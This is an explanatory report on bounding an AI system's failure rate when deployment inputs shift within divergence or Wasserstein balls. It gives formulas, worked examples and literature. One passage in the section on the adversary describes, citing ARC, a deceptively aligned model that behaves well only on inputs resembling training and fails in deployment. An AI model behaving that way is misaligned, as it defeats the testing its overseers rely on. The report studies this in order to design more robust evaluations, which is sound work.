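# Bounding an AI system's failure rate when its inputs shift within a divergence or Wasserstein ball

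## Why a measured failure rate needs a bound for shifted inputs

Distributionally robust evaluation bounds how often a system may fail on inputs that differ from its test inputs. A tester measures the failure rate on the test inputs, decides how far the inputs in use might depart from them, and computes the highest failure rate that any shift within that limit could produce. The mathematics was developed in operations research and statistics, and researchers have since applied it to problems ranging from the solvency of insurers to the accuracy of large image classifiers.

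Multiplying a measured failure rate by expected traffic to predict failures assumes that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test prompts. For a system that fails on 1 in 10,000 test inputs, this calculation predicts about 100 failures a day at a million queries a day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does this for language models. It estimates a failure rate from 9,000 generations per model over 90 prompts, then multiplies by the number of queries to predict incidents. Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even rare behaviours will occur at billions of queries a day.

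Suppose a system fails on 1 in 10,000 test inputs, and all the failures are on requests in one language. That language makes up 1 in 5,000 test inputs, and the system fails on half of them. In a country where one request in ten is in that language, the same system would fail on 5% of requests, 500 times the measured rate. Real scores also change when inputs shift, though by less. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a language model safety benchmark with a maximum score of 1, most models scored somewhat lower on prompts in languages other than English. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.12 lower and Llama 3 8B scored 0.08 lower. Modernised versions of the prompts also lowered scores on average, mainly for the more compliant models.

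Very small failure rates have the most room to grow. Partly for this reason, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, studies how to estimate the probability of rare model behaviour. According to its paper *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, events that are extremely rare in training may become more likely in deployment, either because an attacker chooses the inputs or because the model learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton, who worked on that research, calls this the main reason for interest in tiny probabilities.

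A measured failure rate can't bound the failure rate on new inputs if those inputs are unrestricted, since the system might fail on all of them. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) notes that any statement about performance under shift needs assumptions about the kind and degree of the shift. The bounds described here assume a limit, given as a single number, on the distance between the original and shifted distributions.

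### The claim and its terms

The *reference distribution*, P, is the distribution of inputs on which someone tested the system. The *deployment distribution*, Q, is the distribution of inputs the system receives in use. The *failure region*, A, is the set of inputs on which the system fails. The *nominal failure rate*, p, is P(A), the probability of A under P, which is 1 in 10,000 here. A user wants to know Q(A), the probability of A under Q.

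Choose a measure of distance D between distributions and a number ρ, the *radius*. The *ball* is the set of all distributions within distance ρ of P. The *worst-case failure rate* is the highest value of Q(A) for any Q in the ball (strictly the supremum, since no single distribution may reach it). A *certificate* is a proved statement of the form:

> If D(Q, P) ≤ ρ, then Q(A) ≤ b.

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022) state the claim more generally in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, replacing Q(A) with the expected value of a loss. A loss of 1 on the failure region and 0 elsewhere recovers the version above. The worst-case failure rate is the smallest b for which the claim holds. A larger b is also valid but less informative. A bound is *vacuous* if it is too high to exclude any failure rate the user cares about, with b = 100% as the extreme case.

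A certificate with b = 0.3% guarantees an average of at most 3 failures per 1,000 inputs for every deployment distribution inside the ball, but it doesn't show that the actual distribution is inside. The bound also applies to the average over all users, not to each user, so one group could have a failure rate far above b while the overall rate stays below it.

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt may fail on one run and pass on the next. Sometimes, too, the input alone does not determine the right answer. The definitions still apply in both cases if "input" means the input together with the random draw, or together with the correct answer. However, the ball then also contains distributions in which the random draws or the answers have shifted, which can make the bound looser than it needs to be.

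### Reweighting inputs and moving them

The value of b depends heavily on the choice of D, which is usually an f-divergence or a Wasserstein distance. Broadly speaking, a shift within an f-divergence ball makes existing inputs more or less frequent. A shift within a Wasserstein ball can also move probability to inputs that never occurred in testing, and the more those inputs differ from the tested ones, the more the move adds to the distance.

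A small example shows both. A system reads scanned forms and fails whenever a form is tilted by 2 degrees or more. In testing, 60% of the forms were straight, 30% had a tilt of 1 degree and 10% a tilt of 2 degrees, so the nominal failure rate is 10%. Now consider two deployments:

- *Reweighted*: the same kinds of form arrive in different proportions, 50% straight, 30% at 1 degree and 20% at 2 degrees.
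- *Moved*: a third of the 1-degree forms now arrive at 3 degrees, a tilt absent from the test. The proportions are 60% straight, 20% at 1 degree, 10% at 2 degrees and 10% at 3 degrees.

The system fails on 20% of forms in both. How far each deployment lies from the reference distribution depends on the measure.

An f-divergence works from the *likelihood ratio* L(x) = Q(x)/P(x), which tells how many times more probable an input x is in deployment than in testing (for continuous inputs, a ratio of densities). In the reweighted case L is 5/6 for straight forms, 1 for forms at 1 degree and 2 for forms at 2 degrees. The divergence is the average under P of f(L), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so that it vanishes when the distributions agree. If Q gives weight to inputs that have none under P, the definition needs an extra term, which for some choices of f is infinite. Writing E_P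 and E_Q for averages under the two distributions, the members used here are:

- Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[ln L], with the natural logarithm.
- Chi-square divergence: χ²(Q‖P) = E_P[L²] − 1, the P-average of the squared likelihood ratio minus one.
- Squared Hellinger distance: H²(Q, P) = 1 − E_P[√L], which equals half the sum over inputs of (√Q(x) − √P(x))². It runs from 0 to 1.
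- Total variation: TV(Q, P) is the largest gap between Q(B) and P(B) over all sets of inputs B. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between Q(x) and P(x), and also runs from 0 to 1.

KL and chi-square divergences can change when P and Q are swapped, so the deployment distribution always comes first here. Some definitions of the Hellinger distance omit the factor of one half, so a radius based on one of them needs converting.

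The *Wasserstein distance* W(Q, P) between two distributions Q and P is based on a *ground metric* d(x, x′), a distance between single inputs. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, picture the distributions as piles of sand. A transport plan specifies how much sand to move from each place to each other place so that one pile takes the shape of the other. W(Q, P) is the average distance the sand moves under the plan that makes this average smallest. Versions of higher order k average the k-th power of the distance and then take the k-th root. The order is 1 unless stated otherwise.

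With tilt in degrees as the ground metric, the two deployments compare as follows.

| | Reweighted | Moved |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 20% | 20% |
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.20 degrees | 0.20 degrees |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.011 | 0.055 |
| KL divergence | 0.047 | infinite |
| Chi-square divergence | 0.117 | infinite |

The KL divergence is 0.5 ln(5/6) + 0.3 ln 1 + 0.2 ln 2 for the reweighted case. For the moved case it is infinite because forms at 3 degrees have probability zero under P, so no KL or chi-square ball of any radius contains that deployment. Gao and Kleywegt, in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016), consider this a defect because such balls leave out too many relevant distributions. Blanchet and Murthy, in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016), add that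 two distributions can produce the same samples with high probability and still have infinite KL divergence. Total variation and Hellinger balls do allow a limited amount of probability on new inputs.

Divergences also don't depend on how similar two inputs are. If the failing forms in the reweighted case were tilted by 40 degrees instead of 2, every divergence in the table would stay the same, but the Wasserstein distance would rise from 0.2 to 4 degrees. Gao and Kleywegt conclude from a numerical comparison that Wasserstein balls are likely to give more realistic worst cases. That seems right when the ground metric measures a real similarity, as it does for page tilt, but it is much less clear for sentences, where someone has to invent the metric first.

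### The shift as an adversary with a budget

It helps to picture the worst case as chosen by an adversary. After the tester fixes the system, the adversary looks at the reference distribution and the failure region, then picks the deployment distribution in the ball that produces the most failures. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) calls this a strong adversary because it chooses after seeing both the model and the data distribution. The adversary is still limited by a budget, which applies to the distribution as a whole. For divergences, *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversary who can change the relative weight of each sample, subject to a budget.

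The radius therefore places the assessment between an average-case test and an unrestricted attack. At radius zero, the ball contains only P, so the worst-case rate is the nominal rate that an ordinary test estimates. At the other extreme, an attacker who can pick any input makes the system fail every time, provided a failing input exists. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that a Wasserstein ball reaches this extreme once its radius is as large as the greatest distance between any two inputs, because it then contains every distribution that puts all its weight on a single input.

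For KL the upper end is easy to locate. To reach 100% failures at the lowest cost, the opponent removes all passing inputs and makes every failing input 1/p times more likely. With p at 1 in 10,000 the likelihood ratio on the failure region is 10,000, and the KL divergence is ln 10,000, about 9.2. Any KL ball with a smaller radius rules the free attacker out. (The matching chi-square figure is 9,999, so radii for different divergences are not comparable as bare numbers.)

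A total variation ball can represent a hostile minority of users, with the radius as their share of the traffic. Suppose 1% of the traffic comes from people who have found inputs that always fail, and the other 99% follows the reference distribution. The deployment distribution then lies within total variation 0.01 of the reference distribution, and the failure rate is about 1.01%. Kuhn and colleagues trace the idea to Peter Huber's contamination model in statistics, where an arbitrary distribution supplies a fixed fraction of the data.

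An adversary confined to a Wasserstein ball is weak only compared with an attacker who can submit anything. A common model of attack lets someone alter every input by at most a set amount. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, prove that an adversary who moves the whole distribution within a Wasserstein ball of the same numerical size does at least as much damage. In the scanned forms example, an attacker who can tilt each form by up to 0.2 degrees cannot raise the failure rate, because a form at 1 degree only reaches 1.2. An adversary with an *average* budget of 0.2 degrees can leave 80% of the forms alone and tilt the remaining 20% from 1 degree to 2, which raises the failure rate from 10% to 30%. The two adversaries are equivalent only at infinite order, where the Wasserstein distance limits the largest move instead of the average one.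 *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) also describes the distributional threat as strictly stronger at every finite order.

In most real shifts, such as when customers change or a product enters a new market, nobody steers the new inputs towards the failure region. The worst case may then be far worse than anything that happens, and *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) warns that divergence balls over all features of the data at once may be overly conservative. ARC describes a case where pessimism looks better justified. A deceptively aligned model, one that behaves well only when its inputs resemble training, would fail on the inputs that distinguish use from testing, so ordinary deployment would move inputs into the failure region without anyone steering them. If those inputs have zero probability under P, a KL ball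 misses them, so ARC suggests an input distribution wide enough to give some probability to anything the model could meet.

### From inventory planning to the evaluation of fixed models

The approach goes back to Herbert Scarf's 1958 RAND paper, *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem*, which concerns how much of an item to buy to meet future demand. Scarf assumed that the buyer knows the mean and variance of demand but not its distribution, and looked for the order that does best under the worst distribution with that mean and variance. Robust optimisation, which Soyster proposed in 1973 and others revived in the late 1990s, dropped probabilities and guarded against the worst value in a set. As Kuhn and colleagues recount, that could be too cautious for practical use, and distributionally robust optimisation combined probabilities with worst-case protection by guarding against the worst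 distribution in a set.

The early sets of distributions, like Scarf's, fixed a few moments such as the mean and variance. Very different distributions can share these moments, so the set stays large however much data one collects. Ben-Tal and colleagues in 2013 and Wang, Glynn and Ye in 2016 instead used a ball around a reference distribution, whose radius one can shrink to zero.

Machine learning researchers adopted the ball for two purposes that are easy to confuse. The first is to account for having only a finite sample from P, in which case the radius should shrink as the sample grows. The second is to account for a deployment distribution that differs from P. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) trains models for the second purpose and keeps the radius fixed, because more test data does not bring the deployment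 distribution closer to P.

Most of this literature is about how to choose something, such as an order quantity or a model's parameters, to minimise the highest expected loss in the ball. Evaluating an existing system requires solving only the inner problem, which is to find that system's highest failure rate in the ball. Kuhn and colleagues call this "nature's subproblem". Blanchet and Murthy solve it for insurance by bounding the probability of ruin over all models within a transport distance of a convenient baseline. The futures in which an insurer's reserves run out correspond to the failure region. In machine learning, *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) assesses a pre-trained classifier by its expected loss on the worst fraction of the data, and *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* states its aim as "worst-case evaluation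 of a fixed model, not optimization".

From here on, this report covers evaluation, which is in some ways easier than training. Yu and colleagues observe that an evaluation measure does not have to be one that a training algorithm can optimise, so a count of failures is enough. Evaluation also suits a user who cannot retrain the system and only has to decide whether and where to use it. Because the system is fixed, its failure region A is fixed too, and the opponent only has to work out how much probability the budget allows it to move into A.

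## The highest failure rate within a divergence ball

When each input either passes or fails, the adversary chooses only q, the probability of failure after the shift. The highest q in an f-divergence ball depends only on the nominal failure rate p, the radius ρ and the choice of f, whether the inputs are images or long conversations.

### Reducing the problem to two coins

Suppose someone records each input only as a pass or a failure. Under the reference distribution P, the record behaves like a coin that lands on "fail" with probability p. Under the deployment distribution Q, it behaves like a coin that does so with probability q. The *data-processing inequality*, a standard result in information theory, states that throwing away detail never increases an f-divergence. The two coins are therefore at most as far apart as the full distributions:

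> p f(q/p) + (1 − p) f((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ D_f(Q‖P)

The left side is the *Bernoulli divergence* of q from p. *Finite-Sample Binary Hypothesis Testing via Rényi Divergences* (2026) proves the inequality for any f-divergence. The main idea is to use the convexity of f. The likelihood ratio L averages q/p over the failure region, so the average of f(L) there is at least f(q/p). By the same argument, the average of f(L) over the passing inputs is at least f((1 − q)/(1 − p)). Weighting these two lower bounds by p and 1 − p and adding them gives the left side.

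The two sides are equal when L is constant on each part. The adversary can therefore reach a failure rate of q with the least divergence by multiplying the probability of every failing input by q/p and that of every passing input by (1 − q)/(1 − p). So the worst-case failure rate is the largest q whose Bernoulli divergence from p is at most ρ.

In the scanned forms example, the reweighted deployment reached 20% failures at a KL divergence of 0.047 by taking all the extra weight from straight forms. An efficient adversary would instead multiply the shares of both kinds of passing form by 8/9, leaving 53.3% straight and 26.7% at 1 degree. This also produces 20% failures, but at a smaller KL divergence of 0.044.

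Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, use this reduction to set thresholds for prediction sets that must stay reliable under shift. Hu, Hong and So (2013), in *Ambiguous Probabilistic Programs*, reach a similar result through optimisation theory. They also point out that the decision with the lowest nominal failure probability has the lowest worst-case failure probability, whatever the divergence and radius. A divergence bound therefore changes the failure rates of two systems tested on the same distribution but never reverses their ranking.

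The bound also doesn't account for what the failures have in common. In the earlier example where all failures are in one language and the failure rate rises to 5%, the KL divergence of the shift is 0.53. The worst-case failure rate for a KL ball of that radius is 9.0%, because the adversary can make failures more common without also making correctly handled requests in that language more common.

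### The solution for each divergence

Putting each f into the two-coin condition gives the following worst-case failure rates. All of them stop at 100%.

- **Total variation:** p + ρ.
- **Chi-square:** p + √(ρp(1 − p)). The Bernoulli chi-square divergence is (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)), which one can solve directly for q.
- **KL:** the value of q above p that solves q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = ρ. There is no simple formula, but the left side rises steadily from 0 as q moves from p towards 1, so a computer can find the answer by repeatedly halving an interval.
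- **Likelihood-ratio cap:** kp, if no input may become more than k times as probable as it was in testing.
- **Squared Hellinger:** the square of (1 − ρ)√p + √(ρ(2 − ρ)(1 − p)), as long as ρ is at most 1 − √p. For larger radii the rate is 100%. Weber and colleagues' derivation with Gram matrices gives the same value for yes-or-no failures.

A likelihood-ratio cap is the limiting case of the Rényi divergences, a family that also includes KL.

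The table gives the worst-case failure rate for four nominal rates, with a radius of 0.1 for each divergence and a cap of 2 on the likelihood ratio.

| Ball | p = 1 in 100 | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in a million | p = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Hellinger, 0.1 | 27% | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Total variation, 0.1 | 11% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| KL, 0.1 | 8.1% | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.68% |
| Chi-square, 0.1 | 4.1% | 0.33% | 0.032% | 0.0010% |
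| Likelihood-ratio cap, 2 | 2% | 0.02% | 0.0002% | 0.0000002% |

These figures depend on knowing p. A tester who has only a sample can replace p with an upper confidence limit on it, because the formulas all increase with p.

Solving for p instead of q gives the highest nominal rate that keeps the worst-case rate within a given limit. *Data-driven Chance Constrained Stochastic Program* (Jiang and Guan, 2013) does this for decisions, such as choosing an investment portfolio, that may violate a constraint only with small probability. Suppose a user will accept at most 1% failures. With a cap of 2, the system needs a nominal rate of 0.5% or lower. With a chi-square radius of 0.1 it needs 0.084%, and with a KL radius of 0.1 it needs about 1 in 6 million. With a total variation or Hellinger radius of 0.1, no nominal rate is low enough, because the bounds exceed 1% even as p approaches zero.

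The KL requirement also tightens very quickly as the radius grows. Hu and colleagues calculate that keeping the worst-case failure rate at 5% requires a nominal rate of 0.27% at radius 0.1, but about 4 in 100 billion at radius 1, which is too low for most testers to demonstrate by sampling.

Hu and colleagues also consider a floor on the likelihood ratio. Suppose every input keeps at least 95% of the probability it had in testing. The adversary can then take at most 5% of the weight away from passing inputs, so the failure rate is at most 5% + 0.95p, even if the likelihood ratio has no cap. For p = 1% this bound is 5.95%, compared with 10% under a cap of 10. A floor may be easier to justify than a cap when a user expects the old traffic to continue with a limited amount of new traffic added.

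Sources also scale the other divergences differently, as they do the Hellinger distance. Jiang and Guan define variation distance without the factor of one half, so their radius is twice the total variation used here. Cauchois and colleagues have 2ρ under the square root in their chi-square formula, which matches a definition with an extra factor of one half. At p = 1 in 10,000, a radius of 0.1 under that definition gives a highest failure rate of 0.46% instead of 0.33%.

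### Why equal radii give such different bounds

The divergences differ mainly in how heavily they penalise large likelihood ratios. The next table illustrates this by fixing the shift and giving the smallest radius, or the smallest cap, that includes it and so allows a failure rate of 1%.

| Measure | From 1 in 10,000 to 1% | From 1 in a billion to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Hellinger | 0.0041 | 0.0050 |
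| Total variation | 0.0099 | 0.010 |
| KL | 0.036 | 0.15 |
| Chi-square | 0.98 | 100,000 |
| Likelihood-ratio cap | 100 | 10 million |

Total variation distance measures how much probability moves. Shifting 1% of the probability into the failure region gives a distance of about 0.01, whether failures were previously rare or extremely rare. Squared Hellinger distance behaves similarly, but is about half as large for small shifts.

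KL also depends on the ratio q/p, but only through its logarithm. When p and q are both small and q is much larger than p, the KL divergence is roughly q(ln(q/p) − 1). If p is 100,000 times smaller and q is unchanged, the bracket grows by only ln 100,000, about 11.5. The chi-square divergence is roughly q times q/p, so it grows 100,000-fold. Under a likelihood-ratio cap, q/p cannot exceed k. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* describes the same pattern for training. When f grows like a higher power of the likelihood ratio, the ball at a given radius is smaller and the worst case is less severe.

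The balls with lower figures in the first table also leave out more deployments, so the lower figures are not better guarantees. In the language example, the shift has a total variation of just under 0.1, a squared Hellinger distance of 0.047, a KL divergence of 0.53, a chi-square divergence of about 50, and a largest likelihood ratio of 500. Of the five balls in the table, only the total variation and Hellinger balls contain this deployment, and its failure rate of 5% is within their bounds of 10% and 20%. The chi-square certificate of 0.33% is still true, but it does not apply to this deployment.

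The KL radius at which the worst-case failure rate reaches 100%, ln(1/p), is also a threshold in reinforcement learning. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, study planning when the probabilities of each action's outcomes may shift within a KL ball. They prove that once the radius reaches ln(1/p), where p is now the smallest positive probability of any outcome, the problem becomes planning for the worst possible path.

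### Failures that no test input could trigger

A distribution Q is *absolutely continuous* with respect to P if every set of inputs with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Deployment then produces only inputs that testing could also have produced. Every distribution in a KL or chi-square ball satisfies this condition, as does every distribution under a likelihood-ratio cap, so if p is exactly zero, the worst-case failure rate in these balls is also zero.

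Kuhn and colleagues explain the difference between divergences by how fast f grows. Each unit of probability that Q places on inputs impossible under P adds the limit of f(t)/t, as t grows, to the divergence. For KL and chi-square this limit is infinite. For total variation it is one half, and removing the same probability from the old inputs adds the other half. A distribution in a total variation ball of radius ρ can therefore place probability ρ on entirely new failures. For squared Hellinger distance the figure is 2ρ − ρ², or 19% at a radius of 0.1, which explains the last entry in its row of the first table.

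The order of the arguments in the KL divergence also matters. Kuhn and colleagues note that KL with P and Q swapped has a finite limit, so it admits new inputs. At a radius of 0.1, the swapped version allows failures on new inputs with total probability up to 1 − e^(−0.1), about 9.5%, while the version used here allows none.

Suppose a tester draws prompts from a generator that writes only in English, and the system fails on a string of symbols that the generator can never produce. That string has no effect on the nominal failure rate or on a KL certificate. If users send it in even one request per billion, the deployment distribution lies outside every KL ball around the generator's distribution, and the certificate no longer covers it.

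A total variation or Hellinger certificate does cover the string, as long as its share of requests is small enough. But no amount of testing can bring the bound below ρ for total variation, or below 2ρ − ρ² for squared Hellinger. A system with no failing inputs has a true worst-case rate of zero, but a tester who only samples from P can't distinguish it from a system whose failing inputs all have probability zero under P.

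Kuhn and colleagues report that some work on total variation separately requires absolute continuity. With that restriction and a radius of 0.1, the worst-case failure rate is zero for a system with p = 0 but 10% for a system with p = 1 in a trillion. No practical test could distinguish the two systems, so the unrestricted ball seems more sensible for testers who want to use total variation.

The alternative is to widen P, as ARC suggests. Jiang and Guan remark that one can slightly modify an estimated density to make it positive everywhere, which removes the formal obstacle. This helps a tester only if the added inputs are part of the test. For example, if random strings and unusual formats made up 1% of the test distribution, failures on them would count towards p, and a shift within a KL or chi-square ball could then make those failures more frequent. An input with positive but tiny probability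 remains a problem in practice, since the tester may never draw it. The certificate covers it in theory, provided the value of p allows for failures that the sample missed.

### Failures that differ in severity

Some failures are worse than others, so let ℓ(x) be a *loss* that measures how bad the outcome is on input x. The adversary now maximizes the average loss, and the two-coin reduction no longer gives the exact answer.

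The yes-or-no formulas still give a bound if the loss has a known maximum. Once the loss is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, ℓ(x) can be treated as the probability that input x triggers an alarm. The overall probability of an alarm then equals the average loss, so the formulas apply with the average loss in place of p. *Lower bounds for Bayesian CVaR in interactive problems with local differential privacy* (2026) uses a reduction of this kind to bound average losses from above and below.

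In a hypothetical test of 1,000 answers scored for harm from 0 to 10, 900 answers score 0, 80 score 1, 15 score 4 and 5 score 10, for an average of 0.19. With a KL radius of 0.1, the two-coin bound on the average score is 1.06. This bound holds for any set of scores with that average, including the worst one, in which 19 answers score 10 and the rest score 0. In this test, most of the harm comes from answers that score 1 or 4, so the exact worst-case average must be below 1.06.

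The exact value comes from a *dual* problem, which replaces the search over distributions with a search over two numbers. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* gives it in this form:

> highest average loss = minimum over λ ≥ 0 and η of { E_P[λ f\*((ℓ − η)/λ)] + λρ + η }

Here f\*(s), the convex conjugate of f, is the largest value of st − f(t) over all t. The formula comes from maximising the average loss under Q, E_P[Lℓ], subject to two constraints under P: L must average 1, and f(L) must average at most ρ. We give the divergence constraint a multiplier λ ≥ 0 and the total-probability constraint a multiplier η. With these fixed, the adversary can maximise L(ℓ − η) − λf(L) separately for each input, which gives the term with f\*. The best pair of multipliers gives the exact value, but any pair gives a valid upper bound, so a tester can stop the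 search early and still have a certificate.

For KL, one of the two prices drops out:

> highest average loss = minimum over λ > 0 of { λ ln E_P[e^(ℓ/λ)] + λρ }

*Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* shows that this approach turns the worst-case decision problem into a single convex minimisation. In the harm example, the minimum is 0.80. The worst distribution multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(ℓ/λ), with λ about 4, so an answer that scores 10 gets a much larger factor than one that scores 1.

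Chi-square has a simpler bound. A formula in the survey by Kuhn and colleagues implies that the average loss under Q is at most the average under P plus √(ρ × variance of the loss under P). For a yes-or-no failure, the variance is p(1 − p), so the bound reduces to the earlier formula. In the harm example, a radius of 0.1 gives a bound of 0.47, which is the exact worst case because the likelihood ratio needed to reach it is never negative.

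A likelihood-ratio cap has the most direct interpretation. If no input may become more than k times as probable, the adversary does best by keeping only the worst 1/k of the test distribution. The highest average loss is then the average over that share, which is called the *conditional value-at-risk* in finance. The worst 500 answers have an average score of 0.38 with a cap of 2, and the worst 50 average 2.8 with a cap of 20. As Duchi and Namkoong explain, the conditional value-at-risk is also the average loss for the worst subpopulation that makes up at least 1/k of the test distribution, even if nobody can name that group in advance.

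Under the other divergences, the worst case also puts extra weight on the worst tail. For the chi-square ball, Duchi and Namkoong show that the worst case depends only on losses above a threshold η, and that larger excesses count more than proportionally. They describe the worst case over a general f-divergence ball as a mixture of tail averages, in which the adversary chooses how much weight to give tails of different sizes. They add that a given radius is hard to translate into a single subpopulation size. The cap is therefore easier to explain to a user, who may have some idea of how small a group could come to dominate the traffic but probably has no view on a chi-square radius.

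The total variation bound depends on the largest possible loss. The adversary replaces the mildest 10% of answers with the worst possible answer, which raises the average score in the example from 0.19 to 1.19. If the loss has no upper limit, as with financial damage, the bound can be infinite. The KL bound is finite only if the average of e^(ℓ/λ) is finite for some λ, while the chi-square bound needs only the variance of the loss to be finite.

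## The highest failure rate within a Wasserstein ball

Unlike in a divergence ball, the worst-case failure rate in a Wasserstein ball depends on how close the passing inputs are to failing. The *distance to failure* of an input x, written d(x, A), is the smallest distance from x to any input in the failure region A. It is zero if the system fails on x. In the scanned forms example, where the system fails at tilts of 2 degrees or more, a straight form has a distance to failure of 2 degrees and a form tilted by 1 degree has a distance of 1 degree.

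### From transport plans to an enlarged failure region

Blanchet and Murthy start from the *primal problem*, the search for the worst-case failure rate itself, and rewrite it as a search over transport plans. A plan pairs each input X from the reference distribution with a destination Y, which may be X itself. The adversary wants the plan under which Y fails most often, subject to a limit on the average move:

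> maximise Pr(Y ∈ A), subject to E[d(X, Y)] ≤ ρ

There are infinitely many plans, but penalizing movement makes the problem much simpler. Suppose the adversary gains 1 for each failure and loses λ for each unit of distance it moves an input. It should either move a passing input x to the nearest failing input, for a net gain of 1 − λd(x, A), or leave it where it is, for a net gain of 0. The best net gain is therefore (1 − λd(x, A))⁺, where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. For an input that already fails, the formula gives 1.

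A plan's failure rate equals its average net gain plus its average payment. The average net gain is at most E_P[(1 − λd(X, A))⁺], and a plan within the budget pays at most λρ. The sum of these two limits is an upper bound on the worst-case failure rate for any price λ. Blanchet and Murthy's main theorem shows that the best price makes the bound exact:

> worst-case failure rate = minimum over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ + E_P[(1 − λd(X, A))⁺] }

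This *dual problem* has one unknown number and involves no distribution other than P. As with the dual for divergences, a tester who stops at a value that is not quite the best still has a valid certificate. The theorem requires the failure region to be closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, but places few restrictions on the inputs, which can even be random paths over time. Gao and Kleywegt published a very similar result a few days later.

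The best price also shows what the worst deployment looks like. Moving an input pays only if its distance to failure is below 1/λ. The adversary moves every input nearer than this cut-off and leaves the rest alone, because the nearest inputs give the most failures per unit of distance. The cut-off u is the point where the budget runs out, so the distances to failure of all inputs within u, averaged over P with every other input counted as zero, must come to ρ. This gives Blanchet and Murthy's second result:

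> worst-case failure rate = P(d(X, A) ≤ u)

The right side is the reference probability of an *enlarged failure region*, which contains the failing inputs and every input within distance u of a failing input. If the budget is large enough to move every input into the failure region, the optimal multiplier is zero and the worst-case failure rate is 100%.

Suppose a system fails on scanned forms tilted by 2 degrees or more, and the tilts in testing are spread evenly between 0 and 2 degrees, so almost no form fails. If the tilts can shift by 0.01 degrees on average, the cut-off is 0.2 degrees. A tenth of the forms are tilted by at least 1.8 degrees, and they are on average 0.1 degrees from failure, so moving them all to failure shifts the tilts by exactly 0.01 degrees on average. The worst-case failure rate is therefore 10%. A KL certificate for the same system would give a failure rate of zero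 at any radius. When failures are rare under a Gaussian distribution, enlarging the failure region by the cut-off can raise the failure rate by many orders of magnitude.

### An example with 1,000 test inputs

*Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2018) gives the solution when the reference distribution consists of a finite set of test inputs. The adversary moves inputs to failure, starting with the closest, until the budget runs out. If the remaining budget covers only part of the last input, the adversary moves that fraction of its probability.

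Suppose 1,000 test inputs all pass. Ten lie at distance 1 from failure, 90 at distance 5 and 900 at distance 20. If the inputs can move by an average of 0.05 each, they can move a total distance of 50. Moving the ten nearest inputs to failure uses 10, and the remaining 40 is enough to move eight of the inputs at distance 5. That makes 18 failures in 1,000, so the worst-case failure rate is 1.8%.

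The dual gives the same answer, 1.8%, when the multiplier is 0.2. The multiplier times the radius is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%. The ten nearest inputs each have a net gain of 0.8, which adds 0.8%, and all the others have a net gain of zero. Multipliers of 0.5 and 0.1 give valid but looser bounds of 3% and 5.9%.

Here the cut-off falls exactly on a group of 90 inputs, all at distance 5 from failure. The region within distance 5 has a reference probability of 10%, far above the highest failure rate of 1.8%, because the adversary has enough budget to move only 8 of the 90. The enlarged-region formula assumes that no such group sits on the cut-off. When one does, Blanchet and Murthy let the adversary move each input in the group with the probability that uses up the budget, here 8/90.

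The optimal dual multiplier is also the rate at which the worst-case failure rate grows with the radius. In the example, the worst-case rate rises by one percentage point for each 0.01 of radius until it reaches 1%. It then rises at a fifth of that speed until it reaches 10% at a radius of 0.46, and at a twentieth of the initial speed until it reaches 100% at 18.46. Most of the early increase comes from a few fragile inputs, so a tester who wants a better certificate at small radii should fix those first.

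A user may only need to know whether the worst-case rate stays within some limit. *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2022) gives a test for this. The limit sets how many test inputs may fail. The test adds up that many of the smallest distances to failure and divides the sum by the total number of test inputs. The system passes if the result exceeds the radius. With 1,000 test inputs and a limit of 2%, the 20 smallest distances add up to 60, which gives 0.06. This exceeds the radius of 0.05, so the system passes. With a limit of 1%, the result is 0.01, so the system does not pass.

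The same test can use a tail average. The 2% of inputs nearest to failure have an average distance to failure of 3, and the system passes because this is more than 0.05/0.02 = 2.5. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) applies the dual to classifiers and describes the link to conditional value-at-risk, the tail average used earlier for the likelihood-ratio cap.

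Unlike a divergence ball, a Wasserstein ball can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose a second system fails on 5 of the 1,000 inputs, and the other 995 are each at distance 20 from failure. Its nominal failure rate is 0.5%, compared with zero for the first system. But at a radius of 0.05, its worst-case rate is only 0.75%, compared with 1.8% for the first system.

### Orders 1, 2 and infinity

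A Wasserstein ball of order 2 limits the average squared move to ρ², so one long move uses up much more of that limit than several short moves with the same total length. At infinite order, no input may move farther than ρ. The table gives the example's worst-case failure rate for each order.

| Radius | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.8% | 0.25% | 0% |
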